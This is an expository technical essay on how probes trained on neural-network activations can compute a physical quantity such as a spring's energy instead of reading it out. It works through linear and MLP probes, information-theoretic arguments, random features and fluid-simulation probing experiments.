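# When a probe computes a physical quantity instead of reading it from a neural network

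## Probes, physical state and the problem with energy

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from the internal activity of a larger neural network. If the probe predicts well, the internal activity contains information about the property. Researchers first used probes to look for grammatical and semantic properties in representations of words. They now also probe networks that forecast physical motion, looking for properties such as positions, velocities and energy.

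Energy is an awkward target for this method because it can be calculated from position and velocity with a short formula. A probe flexible enough to apply that formula can predict energy from any network activity that contains position and velocity, even if the network never calculated energy.

### Activations, frozen networks and probes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and usually puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations. For a given input, they form a vector, h, which is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer's output is close to the desired output.

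Probing starts once that training is over. The researcher freezes the network's weights, runs it on a large set of inputs and stores h for each one. The researcher labels each h with the true value of the quantity, taken from a simulator or a formula, and then trains the probe to predict that label from h alone. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) define a probe as a function with trainable parameters that maps the frozen representation to the value of a physical quantity.

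Most of the literature uses two kinds of probe. A linear probe outputs a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

ŷ = w · h + b

An MLP probe (for "multilayer perceptron") is itself a small neural network with one or more hidden layers. With one hidden layer it has the form

ŷ = u · g(Wh + c) + b

where W is a matrix of weights and g is a nonlinear function such as the one that sets negative values to zero. Because of g, an MLP probe with enough hidden units can approximate squares, products and cosines of the activations. A linear probe can only add them up. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, accordingly treat the linear probe as a test of whether a property is linearly accessible, and the MLP probe as a test of whether some more expressive mapping can retrieve it. They also point out that a low score is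 ambiguous: the information may be missing, or the probe may be too weak to get at it.

For a quantity with continuous values the usual score is R². If the true values are yᵢ, their mean is ȳ and the probe's predictions are ŷᵢ, then

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

The denominator is the total squared error from guessing the mean every time. A probe with a tenth of that error has an R² of 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that only matches guessing the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Researchers compute R² on held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit the probe, because a probe with many parameters can memorise the examples it was fitted on. For energy, the held-out examples should come from motions that were not used in fitting, because every moment of a single frictionless motion has the same energy.

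*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a short critical review, traces the method to two groups that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors in 2015. The name "probe" and the best-known metaphor for the method come from computer vision. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) suggests thinking of probes as thermometers that measure the temperature at many places in the network at once. The comparison fits because Alain and Bengio trained their linear probes separately from the network and made sure that measuring never affected it.

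Alain and Bengio's reason for measuring at every layer bears directly on energy. A basic result of information theory, the data processing inequality, implies that a layer cannot add information about the input that the layer before it lacked. A deeper layer can, however, put the information into a more convenient form. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a dump of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain more information than the picture, but only the picture helps a person who has to decide quickly whether to run. So the interesting discovery about a layer is usually that some information has become easy to use, not just that the layer contains it.

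### A mass on a spring

The simplest system in which to see the difficulty is a mass that slides without friction on the end of a spring. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, used it as their first test case and set both the mass and the stiffness of the spring to 1, which removes the constants from every formula. Let x be the position of the mass, measured from the point where the spring is relaxed, and v its velocity. Then

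dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x

The pair (x, v) is the state of the system. The state at one moment determines the motion at every later moment. Physicists often use momentum instead of velocity in the state, but the two are numerically equal when the mass is 1.

The energy is

E = (x² + v²)/2

where v²/2 is the energy of motion and x²/2 is the energy stored in the spring. As the mass swings back and forth these two parts trade off against each other and their sum stays fixed. The equations of motion give this in one line: dE/dt = x·v + v·(−x) = 0. Plotted with x on one axis and v on the other, the states of equal energy form a circle of radius √(2E), and the system travels round its circle for ever.

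A quantity that stays constant throughout each motion is a conserved quantity, or invariant. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) also requires the value to differ between motions, because otherwise any fixed number, such as 7, would be a conserved quantity of every system.

No weighted sum of x and v equals E. The states (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with the mass at rest at either end of its swing, both have energy 1/2. Their midpoint is (0, 0), with the mass at rest at the centre and energy 0. At a midpoint, a weighted sum plus a constant always equals the average of its values at the two ends, so any linear function that was right at both ends would give 1/2 in the middle. Computing E from x and v therefore requires a squaring step. Internò and colleagues measure how far a physical quantity departs from linearity by the greatest rate at which its gradient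 changes from state to state, which they call its curvature. Momentum has a curvature of 0. The spring's energy has gradient (x, v), so its curvature is 1.

The second system that recurs in this literature is the pendulum. Its state consists of an angle θ, measured here from the lowest point, and an angular velocity ω; *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (2026), which works from video of a real pendulum, notes that these two numbers specify the state completely. With mass and length set to 1 and gravity g, the energy is

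E = ω²/2 + g(1 − cos θ)

For small swings, 1 − cos θ is close to θ²/2, so the formula is approximately the same as the spring's apart from the factor g. This approximation fails for large swings, so a probe that computes the pendulum's energy from θ and ω has to approximate a cosine as well as a square. Another complication is that θ and θ + 360° describe the same position.

### How a network can carry the state and never form the energy

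Suppose a network receives the spring's state at one moment and has to predict the state a short time Δt later. The exact answer is

x′ = x cos Δt + v sin Δt
v′ = v cos Δt − x sin Δt

For a fixed Δt, the cosine and sine are constants, so the right answer consists of two weighted sums of x and v. Computing them requires neither squaring nor the energy. The predictions still conserve energy exactly, because the formula rotates the point (x, v) about the origin and a rotation doesn't change the radius. Liao and Cao (2026) make the corresponding observation about the pendulum in *The Objective Decides*: the map from one state to the next is a smooth function of the state that happens to conserve energy and can be computed without using the energy.

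What the network cannot do without is the state. If a layer lost track of x or v, and no connection bypassed that layer, the layers after it could not produce both x′ and v′. So a good predictor carries the state forward in some form. Say that one of its layers holds the two numbers a = x + v and b = x − v. A little algebra gives

E = (a² + b²)/4

An MLP probe on this layer only has to square two activations and add the results. Given enough examples, it will approximate this closely and its held-out R² will be near 1, but the probe does all of the nonlinear computation.

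A score like that is easy to report as a discovery about the network. Belinkov gives the customary wording: when the classifier does well, "we say that the model has learned information relevant for the property". Liao and Cao write more bluntly that when a probe recovers energy or momentum from a model's activations, researchers conclude that the model has learned the quantity, represents it and uses it. For example, in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for activations in a language model that correlate with the energy of a system of masses and springs. They took the correlations to indicate that such models spontaneously form representations aligned with physical concepts. They recognised that correlation doesn't settle whether those activations contribute to the model's predictions, and analysed that separately.

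Papers on world models, networks that learn to predict how an environment changes, often report linear and MLP probes side by side. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents these scores as "a first measure of physical understanding". *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) is more careful, saying that the linear probe measures how directly accessible the information is and the MLP probe measures whether a nonlinear function can still recover it. According to *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), higher performance on an MLP probe indicates "a more entangled representation".

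Position is part of the state, so if an MLP probe extracts it where a linear probe fails, it is reasonable to conclude that the layer held position in a tangled form. The same conclusion can be wrong for energy. A layer that holds x and v as two plain numbers also produces a failing linear probe and a successful MLP probe, because the MLP can compute energy from them. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) cautions that the meaning of an MLP result depends more strongly on the probe's capacity, and for energy that capacity can account for the whole score.

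### Three claims that one score can seem to support

"The network has learned energy" runs together at least three claims:

- The state is present. The layer's activations determine x and v, and therefore E.
- The network has computed the energy. Some layer holds E in a form that needs no further nonlinear work, so that a probe only has to read it out.
- The network uses the energy. Its predictions depend on the value of E that it holds.

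Three networks small enough to write down by hand show how these can differ. In network A, one layer holds x + v and x − v, as above, and the next layer turns them into the next state. Network B adds a third activation, x² + v², to the first of these layers, but every weight leading out of it is zero. Network C has the same activations as B, but it outputs the greatest distance the mass will reach from the centre, which it computes as the square root of the third activation.

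An MLP probe for energy scores close to 1 on all three networks. A linear probe works on B and C, where it needs only a weight of 1/2 on the third activation, but fails on A. No probe can distinguish B from C, because a probe receives only the activations, which are identical in the two networks. To distinguish them, a researcher has to change the third activation and see whether the output changes.

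Much of the literature makes only one distinction, between information that is present in a network and information that the network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) states it as a principle, distinguishing between what can be decoded from a representation and what later computation does decode. Liao and Cao put it as "presence is not use". The distinction is real, and research on physics models respected it early. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) starts from the premise that a network that applies a method must encode the method's intermediate quantities, and then requires separate evidence that the network uses them.

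For energy, the single distinction is too coarse. Information about energy is present wherever the state is, including in the input of a network that takes x and v. A probe score most often seems to establish the middle claim, that the network itself computes energy, but that claim needs its own evidence. Barez and colleagues come close to this point when they warn that a complex probe may show only that a property is computable from a representation, not that the representation encodes it. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) separates five achievements that people tend to lump together as "knowing" an intermediate quantity: the quantity is recoverable, the network computes it exactly, it is available to the prediction, further training preserves it, and the prediction based on it is reliable.

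Liao and Cao count a quantity as decodable only if a linear probe recovers it. This test is stricter than using an MLP probe, so a good score comes closer to supporting the middle claim. It does not fully establish that claim, because a wide layer with random weights also produces many nonlinear functions of its input, and some weighted sum of them may happen to approximate the energy.

Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes to thermometers fits poorly here, because a thermometer only measures temperature, while an MLP probe can compute an energy itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Their paper is about grammar, and they designed its control task, a comparison task with arbitrary labels, for words. But their concern applies beyond language.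 They point out that when a representation loses nothing of the input, a flexible enough probe can be trained to perform any task from it, given enough labelled examples.

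## Why a flexible probe can recover energy from almost any representation

In the spring example, network A stored x + v and x − v, and a probe could recover the energy by squaring those two numbers. A flexible probe can likewise compute the energy from any layer whose activations determine the state, however complicated the encoding.

### Energy as a function of the activations

Write s for the state and f for the part of the network that turns the state into a representation, so that h = f(s). Suppose that f never sends two different states to the same h. Mathematicians call such a map injective. An injective map has an inverse on the values it produces, a function g with g(h) = s, and therefore

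E(s) = E(g(h))

The right-hand side contains only h, so the energy is a function of the activations, whether or not the network ever calculated it. The same is true of the cube of the velocity and every other function of the state, including many that nobody would expect a network to learn.

The probe has to learn this function from examples. MLPs can do so because they are universal approximators, meaning that a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, cite this result with the caveat that the number of hidden units may have to be very large. The function is continuous if the states fill a closed and bounded region, because network layers are continuous and a continuous injective map on such a region has a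 continuous inverse.

A perfect probe can recover energy as long as no two states with different energies share a representation, which is a weaker condition than injectivity. For example, a layer that held only |x| and |v| would represent both ends of the spring's swing identically, but it would still determine x² + v².

Sometimes the input doesn't determine the physical state. A single sharp video frame shows a pendulum's angle but not its angular velocity, so *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* uses windows of consecutive frames. When the input does determine the state, ordinary layers tend to preserve that information. For example, a linear layer with random Gaussian weights is injective with probability one if it has at least as many outputs as inputs.

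A wide enough layer can preserve its input even when its units use ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), a function that replaces negative values with zero, although each unit then outputs zero for about half of all inputs. In *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, Xie (2026) studied how wide such a layer must be to be injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, when its weights are independent Gaussian random numbers and it adds no constants. Near any given input, only the active units respond to small changes. If there are fewer active units than input dimensions, some small change to the input has no effect on the output. The required width therefore depends on the input direction that activates the fewest units. As the dimensions grow, the probability that the layer is injective jumps from 0 to 1 at a critical ratio of outputs to inputs. Xie proved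 that this ratio is at least 4 and less than 7, and numerical calculations put it near 6.7. With deliberately chosen weights, two units per input dimension are enough, because subtracting ReLU(−x) from ReLU(x) gives x back.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If a model starts from random weights and is trained for any finite number of gradient-descent steps, with probability one any two different prompts produce different representations at the last token. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and a finite set of possible prompts. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two different prompts with the same representation. The theorem applies to a language model that receives a list of positions as text, but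 it doesn't cover continuous states.

### No layer holds more information than the input

Information theory gives the same conclusion in a form that ignores how the probe works. The mutual information I(E; h) is the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about E:

I(E; h) = H(E) − H(E | h)

Here H(E) is the entropy of E, which measures the uncertainty in bits, and H(E | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. (For a continuous quantity these numbers can be infinite, so assume that E is rounded to, say, three decimal places.) The network calculates h from s alone, so the data-processing inequality, the result behind Alain and Bengio's remarks on layers, gives

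I(E; h) ≤ I(E; s)

If h preserves the state, we can also calculate s from h, so the same inequality holds in the opposite direction and the two sides are equal. Because s determines E completely, both sides equal H(E), which is all the information there is about the energy. Every state-preserving layer holds this same amount, whether it is early or late, trained or untrained.

Pimentel and colleagues made this argument about grammar. They assumed that the language model BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors, and concluded that its representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They also argued that if probing means estimating mutual information, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. A probe's average logarithmic loss is the true conditional entropy plus a nonnegative term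 for the probe's error, so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this "a false dichotomy" because the two are the same in terms of mutual information. They accepted that a perfect probe therefore provides insight into language but none into the representation. Similarly, a perfect MLP probe for the spring's energy confirms that energy depends on position and velocity, which physicists already knew.

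Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared how much information about parts of speech they could extract from BERT and from fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its vector for a word in context determines which word it is. But it did better in only five languages, and in Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits, even though they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attributed the results in which BERT did worse, which should be impossible, to finite training data. The probes were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract, a notion that Pimentel and colleagues urged others to define.

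### Four untrained units and a linear probe

An obvious precaution is to allow only linear probes, which cannot square anything. The spring shows both why this helps and why it is not enough. Let x and v be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and write ⟨ ⟩ for an average over the data. A linear probe can use x only if x and E are correlated, and they are not:

⟨xE⟩ = ⟨x³⟩/2 + ⟨x⟩⟨v²⟩/2 = 0

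The same holds for v. The best linear probe gives both inputs a weight of zero and always predicts the mean energy, 1/3, so its R² is 0.

Now put the state through a layer of four units that nobody has trained: ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). The first pair adds up to |x| and the other pair to |v|, so a linear probe on this layer can use the absolute values. Let u = |x|, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The averages of u, u², u³ and u⁴ are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which gives

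var(u) = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12
var(u²) = 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45
cov(u, u²) = 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12

The R² for predicting u² from u is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances:

R² = (1/12)² / (1/12 × 4/45) = 15/16 ≈ 0.94

The layer also makes x itself available, but x is uncorrelated with both |x| and x², so it adds nothing. Position and velocity contribute to the energy independently and in equal measure, so 15/16 is also the score for E. The best probe is

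Ê = (|x| + |v|)/2 − 1/6

For a mass at rest in the centre, this formula gives an energy of −1/6, which is physically impossible. The probe still scores 0.94 because its typical error of 0.053 is small compared with the energies' standard deviation of 0.211.

A few more units close most of the remaining gap. A weighted sum of ReLU units in one variable is a chain of straight segments. If k equal segments cover the range from −1 to 1, each is 1/k times as wide as the whole range. The error of the best straight line through a piece of parabola shrinks with the square of the width, and the squared error with the fourth power. The best lines for neighbouring segments also happen to meet, so the chain can follow all of them at once and

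R² = 1 − 1/k⁴

One segment gives a score of 0 and two give 15/16, as before. Four segments give 255/256, or about 0.996, and need only eight fixed units, four for x and four for v. By the same arithmetic, an MLP probe with eight hidden units can reach 0.996 on the raw state. If the layer squares its inputs instead, a linear probe weights x² and v² by 1/2 each and scores exactly 1.

The range of the data matters as much as the layer. If x and v are uniform between 0 and 1, then x takes the place of u in the calculation above, and a linear probe on the raw state already scores 15/16. More generally, let both variables be uniform on a range with centre m and half-width w, and write x = m + wt with t between −1 and 1. Then

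x² = m² + 2mwt + w²t²

A linear probe can predict the middle term, with variance 4m²w²/3, but not the last, with variance 4w⁴/45. The two are uncorrelated, so

R² = 15m² / (15m² + w²)

A range from −0.5 to 1 gives 0.625, and a range from 1 to 2 gives 0.993.

| Data and representation | Linear probe | Probe that can also square |
|---|---|---|
| x and v, each from −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four ReLU units, same range | 15/16 | 1 |
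| x² and v², same range | 1 | 1 |
| x and v, each from 0 to 1 | 15/16 | 1 |

Real data sets can be lopsided in this way by accident. Suppose every recorded motion starts with the mass at rest on the right and stops before the mass reaches the centre. Then x is positive and v is never positive, and a linear probe can predict energy well without x or v being squared anywhere. Recording complete swings removes the correlation that makes this possible.

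### Random features and reservoirs

The four units above are hand-picked, but random ones also work. A method called random features fixes a layer's weights at random and trains only a weighted sum of its outputs, which is the same as fitting a linear probe to an untrained layer.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, calculated how well the method does on quadratic targets. Their inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, and in the simplest case each of N random units squares a random weighted sum of them. Both N and d are large, with a fixed ratio ρ = N/d. For the total energy of many identical springs, E = |s|²/2, their formula reduces to

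R² = ρ / (1 + ρ)

One random unit per input already gives 0.5, and fifteen give 15/16.

Total energy is an unusually easy target because random units that favour no direction mostly respond to the overall size of the state, |s|², which is proportional to the energy. For the difference between the energy of motion and the stored energy, (v² − x²)/2, the same formula gives zero at any ratio ρ. If the springs have a stiffness of 4 instead of 1 and the states keep the same distribution, the score for total energy cannot exceed 25/34, about 0.74. Both limits disappear in a much wider layer, because d(d + 1)/2 squared units can generally express every quadratic function of d inputs. A single spring needs only three such units, so the small systems that researchers like to use as test cases are also the ones where random units make the energy easiest to recover.

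Random ReLU units without added constants have a different limit, because doubling the state doubles all their activations but quadruples the energy. If the states are uniform over a disc, a linear probe on these units can't exceed an R² of 0.96, however many units there are. Adding a random constant to each unit's input removes this limit.

Some targets are harder. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) proves that approximating even a single ReLU unit with random features can require either the number of features or the size of the weights to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Energy is easy to approximate because it is a smooth quadratic function of a few numbers.

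Reservoir computing extends this idea to forecasting. A reservoir is a recurrent network, in which activations at each time step feed into the next, and its random connections stay fixed. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that only a linear readout is trained, by a form of least squares. The paper reviews work in which such systems reconstruct and forecast chaotic motion.

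A reservoir can even supply parts of the state missing from its current input. *Embedding and Approximation Theorems for Echo State Networks* (Hart, Hook and Dawes, 2019) considers a reservoir that receives one number per time step, such as a position. Its activations also depend on earlier inputs, so they can carry information about velocity. If the system's state space has m dimensions, a random reservoir with more than 2m units has a positive probability of preserving the full state, under certain technical conditions. Hart and colleagues conjecture that this probability is one. They also proved that a large enough random reservoir with a suitable structure has a linear readout that predicts the next observation to any desired accuracy.

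A linear probe can recover energy from an untrained network whose only inputs are positions. Researchers can find out how often this happens in actual physics models by probing the same architecture with random weights.

### Information that a limited probe can use

Mutual information is the same for all state-preserving representations because it puts no limit on the computation needed to get from h to E. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the mathematics of Pimentel and colleagues but conclude that mutual information is the wrong goal for probing. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt illustrates the objection with an imaginary box that takes in hard logic problems and outputs a unique serial number for each. The serial number determines the solution because it identifies the problem, but it doesn't help anyone find that solution.

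We can build a similar example for the spring by dividing the square of possible states into a 100 by 100 grid and having a layer replace each cell with its own randomly chosen serial number. The layer preserves all the information about the state at the resolution of the grid. Yet a probe trained on half of the cells can do no better on the other half than guess the mean energy, because neighbouring cells have unrelated serial numbers.

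Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a definition. Choose a class V of probes, each of which maps h to a probability distribution over the target Y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any probe in the class can achieve:

H_V(Y | h) = min over f in V of ⟨−log f(Y | h)⟩

Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction compared with the best prediction that ignores h:

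I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

(Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, a bound that probes in V can approach but may not reach.) If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear probes that predict the mean of a Gaussian with a fixed variance of 1/2, Xu and colleagues show that usable information equals R² times the variance of Y. The spring scores therefore already measure usable information. The variance of the energy is 2/45, so the linearly usable information is 0 for the raw state, 15/16 × 2/45 = 1/24 for the four ReLU units, and the full 2/45 for the squared features.

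Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which doesn't increase the mutual information between a message and its topic but makes the topic far easier to predict. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that deterministic computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power.

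This explains well what it means for a layer to make energy easier to read out, but not why the layer does so. Hewitt argues that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict", and is not concerned with whether the network uses the information. Taken literally, this would mean that four fixed ReLU units know most of the spring's energy.

### What a representation adds to a baseline

A common way to use a baseline B, such as the network's raw input, is to subtract its score from the representation's. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this can hide something. If a representation holds only the part of the answer that the baseline lacks, it may score worse than the baseline on its own and still be informative. Their method, conditional probing, gives the probe both:

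score(B and h together) − score(B alone)

The probe for the second score takes a vector of zeros in place of h, so that both probes have inputs of the same size. If the scores use logarithmic loss, the difference between them estimates the usable information that h adds to B.

For the spring with x and v between 0 and 1, suppose that a layer holds only the number x² + v² − x − v. Up to a constant and a factor, this is the part of the energy formula that a linear probe cannot get from the raw state. A linear probe scores 1/16 on this layer and 15/16 on the raw state. Subtracting the second score from the first gives −7/8, which makes the layer look useless. A linear probe that receives x, v and the layer's number scores 1, so conditional probing gives the layer 1 − 15/16 = 1/16, which is the amount missing from the raw state's score.

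Hewitt and colleagues compared layers of the language models ELMo and RoBERTa after conditioning on the input word vectors. With simple subtraction, ELMo's first contextual layer had 0.20 bits of usable information about broad parts of speech and its second had 0.16. Conditioning halved the gap, with 0.22 bits in the first layer and 0.20 in the second. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information absent from the input persisted into much deeper layers than simple subtraction had indicated.

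For energy, the result of conditional probing depends heavily on the probe class. Network B from the spring example holds x² + v² as an activation. With states again between −1 and 1 and the raw state as the baseline, linear probes give 1 − 0 = 1. Ideal MLP probes give 1 − 1 = 0, because they can already compute the energy from the baseline. So conditional probing with MLPs misses a computation that the network performs. With linear probes it detects that computation, but it also gives 15/16 to the four untrained units.

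Hewitt and colleagues describe the class of probes as a hypothesis about how a representation encodes a property. They say that researchers should choose the class for reasons outside the theory, and they decline to name a correct one. There is a reasonable case for linear probes here, because the next layer of a network usually starts by forming weighted sums, so a linear probe approximates what that layer can obtain without further nonlinear computation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may encode a property in a highly nonlinear form, and so have high mutual information with it but low usable information for linear probes. The spring's plain state has this relationship to energy.

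The choice of baseline can address some problems that the choice of probe class cannot. Conditioning on the activations of an untrained copy of the network, instead of on its input, would discount what the probe can recover from random units and leave what training added. Interventions have a similar problem, because a sufficiently flexible map can pick out activations to change in almost any network.

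### When an invertible layer defeats the probe

A probe may be unable to compute an inverse even when one exists. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes this distinction for language models. Only one text could have produced the hidden states, so recovery has a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues recover the exact text, but their algorithm works one position at a time, running the network on candidate words until the hidden state matches, and an ordinary probe cannot query the network this way. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if someone can find an inversion function in practice.

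A probe may fail because a layer stores a quantity at a very small scale. Suppose the layer holds x and 0.001v. The map from x and v to these activations is invertible, but recovering v takes a weight of 1,000, and many probes penalize large weights. With a penalty of 0.0001 times the squared weight, added to the mean squared error, a linear probe for v would reach only about 0.3% of the correct weight. Rescaling each activation to unit variance before fitting the probe solves this.

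Noise is harder to deal with, because rescaling enlarges it along with the signal. If the layer holds 0.001v plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the best linear estimate of v has an R² of only 1/4. If the noise hides v completely, a perfect probe can still compute x²/2 and add the average of v²/2. This gives an R² of 1/2 for energy, so a middling score can come from a layer that has lost half the state.

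Rounding has a similar effect. Between 512 and 1,024, the common 16-bit format called half precision can only represent multiples of 0.5, so adding a velocity between −1 and 1 to an activation of 700 gives at most five distinct values. Nikolaou and colleagues list this kind of coarse rounding, or quantisation, among the ways their guarantee can fail.

Finally, what a probe can recover depends on the amount of training data. For linear probes with bounded weights, inputs and targets, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of examples. More flexible classes of probe generally need more examples, and recovering energy from a badly scrambled representation, such as the random serial numbers, requires an example of nearly every state. Measures based on description length directly account for this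 difficulty of learning.

In simulated physics, the limits that left Pimentel and colleagues with negative results for Turkish grammar will seldom stop an MLP probe from computing a quantity such as the energy of a spring. A simulator can easily produce labelled examples, the state of a spring or pendulum is only two numbers, and the energy is a smooth function of them.

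## Comparing raw inputs with activations, and linear with MLP probes

An MLP probe can compute a spring's energy from any layer that keeps the state, so its score means little on its own. Researchers usually train a linear probe and an MLP probe on the network's raw input, then train the same two kinds of probe on a layer's activations. Comparing the four scores can narrow down where the nonlinear computation took place.

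### What the four scores can separate

The spring gives exact values. Spread the states evenly over the disc x² + v² ≤ 2, so that all energies between 0 and 1 are equally common, and allow the MLP probe unlimited hidden units and examples. The R² scores are then:

| What the probe receives | Linear probe | Ideal MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input: x and v | 0 | 1 |
| Network A: x + v and x − v | 0 | 1 |
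| Network B: x + v, x − v and x² + v² | 1 | 1 |
| Two dials driven by the energy | 0.11 | 1 |
| x alone | 0 | 1/3 |

The layer with the dials holds four activations: cos 6πE, sin 6πE, cos 8πE and sin 8πE. As the energy E rises from 0 to 1, one dial's hand turns three times and the other's turns four times. The angle between the hands makes one full turn, so it determines the energy. But each hand passes the same position several times, and a weighted sum of the four activations gives only a poor estimate of the energy.

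If a linear probe already does well on the raw input, it can succeed on the activations even if the network hasn't computed the quantity. The quantity may be nearly linear in the inputs, or it may only look linear because the sampled states cover too narrow a range. Network B shows the most favourable pattern. A linear probe fails on the input but succeeds on the layer, so the squaring happened between the two. Training need not be the cause, because untrained units can square numbers approximately. In the last row, the MLP probe does worse on the layer than on the input because the layer has lost information about the velocity.

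The results are hardest to interpret when the MLP probe succeeds on a layer and the linear probe fails. Network A never computes the energy, while the network with the dials computes it completely and then stores it in a nonlinear code. In both networks, the MLP probe scores much higher than the linear probe and the same as an MLP probe on the raw inputs, so the four scores cannot show whether a network computed the energy.

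Probing for position and velocity as well can sometimes show whether a probe reads E or calculates it. The dials carry no information about where the mass is on its circle, so an MLP probe for x would fail on them. If probes can recover E but neither x nor v, the E probe probably did not calculate E from the state, although there are exceptions, such as a layer that holds only |x| and |v|. But a network that predicts motion has to carry the state forward, so the layers of most interest usually contain x and v whether or not they also contain a coded energy.

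A probe on the raw input can also beat one on the activations. Garg and Shani (2026) show this for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*. They changed one spatial relation in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and measured how often a linear probe trained on unaltered captions named the new relation. With chance subtracted, a probe on simple word counts scored 0.37, a probe on CLIP's vector for the whole caption scored 0.07, and a probe on the activations at the relation's own words scored 0.93. CLIP's activations therefore contained the relation, but compressing the caption into one vector made it hard for a linear probe to read. Physics models also produce activations for many image patches or time steps, so averaging them before probing may lose information that the network still contains.

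### PhyIP and the fluid simulations

Internò and colleagues built a protocol called PhyIP (Non-Invasive Physical Probe) around linear probes and comparisons of this kind. It fits a single linear map from frozen activations to a physical quantity one time step ahead, uses the same map at every step, and tests it on simulations whose physical parameters lie outside the training range. It then uses symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to look for a short expression that reproduces the probe's predictions.

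Their theoretical case for linear probes is a bound on the mean squared error of the best linear probe for the change in a quantity between steps:

probe error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

Here ε is the network's prediction error, K is the curvature of the quantity, Var(x) is the spread of the states, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The reasoning is that a network that predicts well must encode the coming change in the state, and a quantity with little curvature changes roughly in proportion to the state. So if a network predicts well, a linear probe should be able to read any quantity that is not too curved accurately from its activations.

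This bound is uninformative for a conserved energy. The energy doesn't change, so a probe that always outputs zero predicts the change perfectly on any network. Internò and colleagues mostly predict the quantity itself in their experiments, rather than its change, so the case for PhyIP depends on the experimental results.

They took three gas simulations from a public benchmark: a two-dimensional turbulent layer that loses heat by radiation, the outer envelope of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. They trained four architectures to predict the next state and probed each for the total internal energy of the gas. They also probed a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on planetary orbits, for gravitational force. These are the correlations between predicted and true values on unseen simulations, with the best-predicting architecture in each of the two gas cases:

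| Probe | Turbulent layer | Red supergiant | Orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on activations | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| MLP, on activations | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Linear with separate weights for each time step | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Linear, on raw inputs | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

In all three columns the linear probe does much better on activations than on raw inputs, as it does for network B. The fourth combination, an MLP probe on raw inputs, is missing.

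The MLP probe's lower scores are not evidence of how the networks store energy or force. An MLP can compute anything a linear probe can, so with perfect training it would score at least as well. In practice, it scores lower when it has too few training examples or fits details that don't carry over to new simulations. On the orbits, the two probes perform about equally. The MLP probe has a lower correlation but also a lower average error, 22.5% against 24.5%.

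The time-dependent probe does best, but Internò and colleagues rightly don't treat this as evidence about the network. A probe that is linear in the activations can still have plenty of capacity to compute. This one has a separate linear map for each time step, so together the maps can follow a curve, as a chain of straight segments can follow a parabola. This only requires the time step to give some indication of where the system is.

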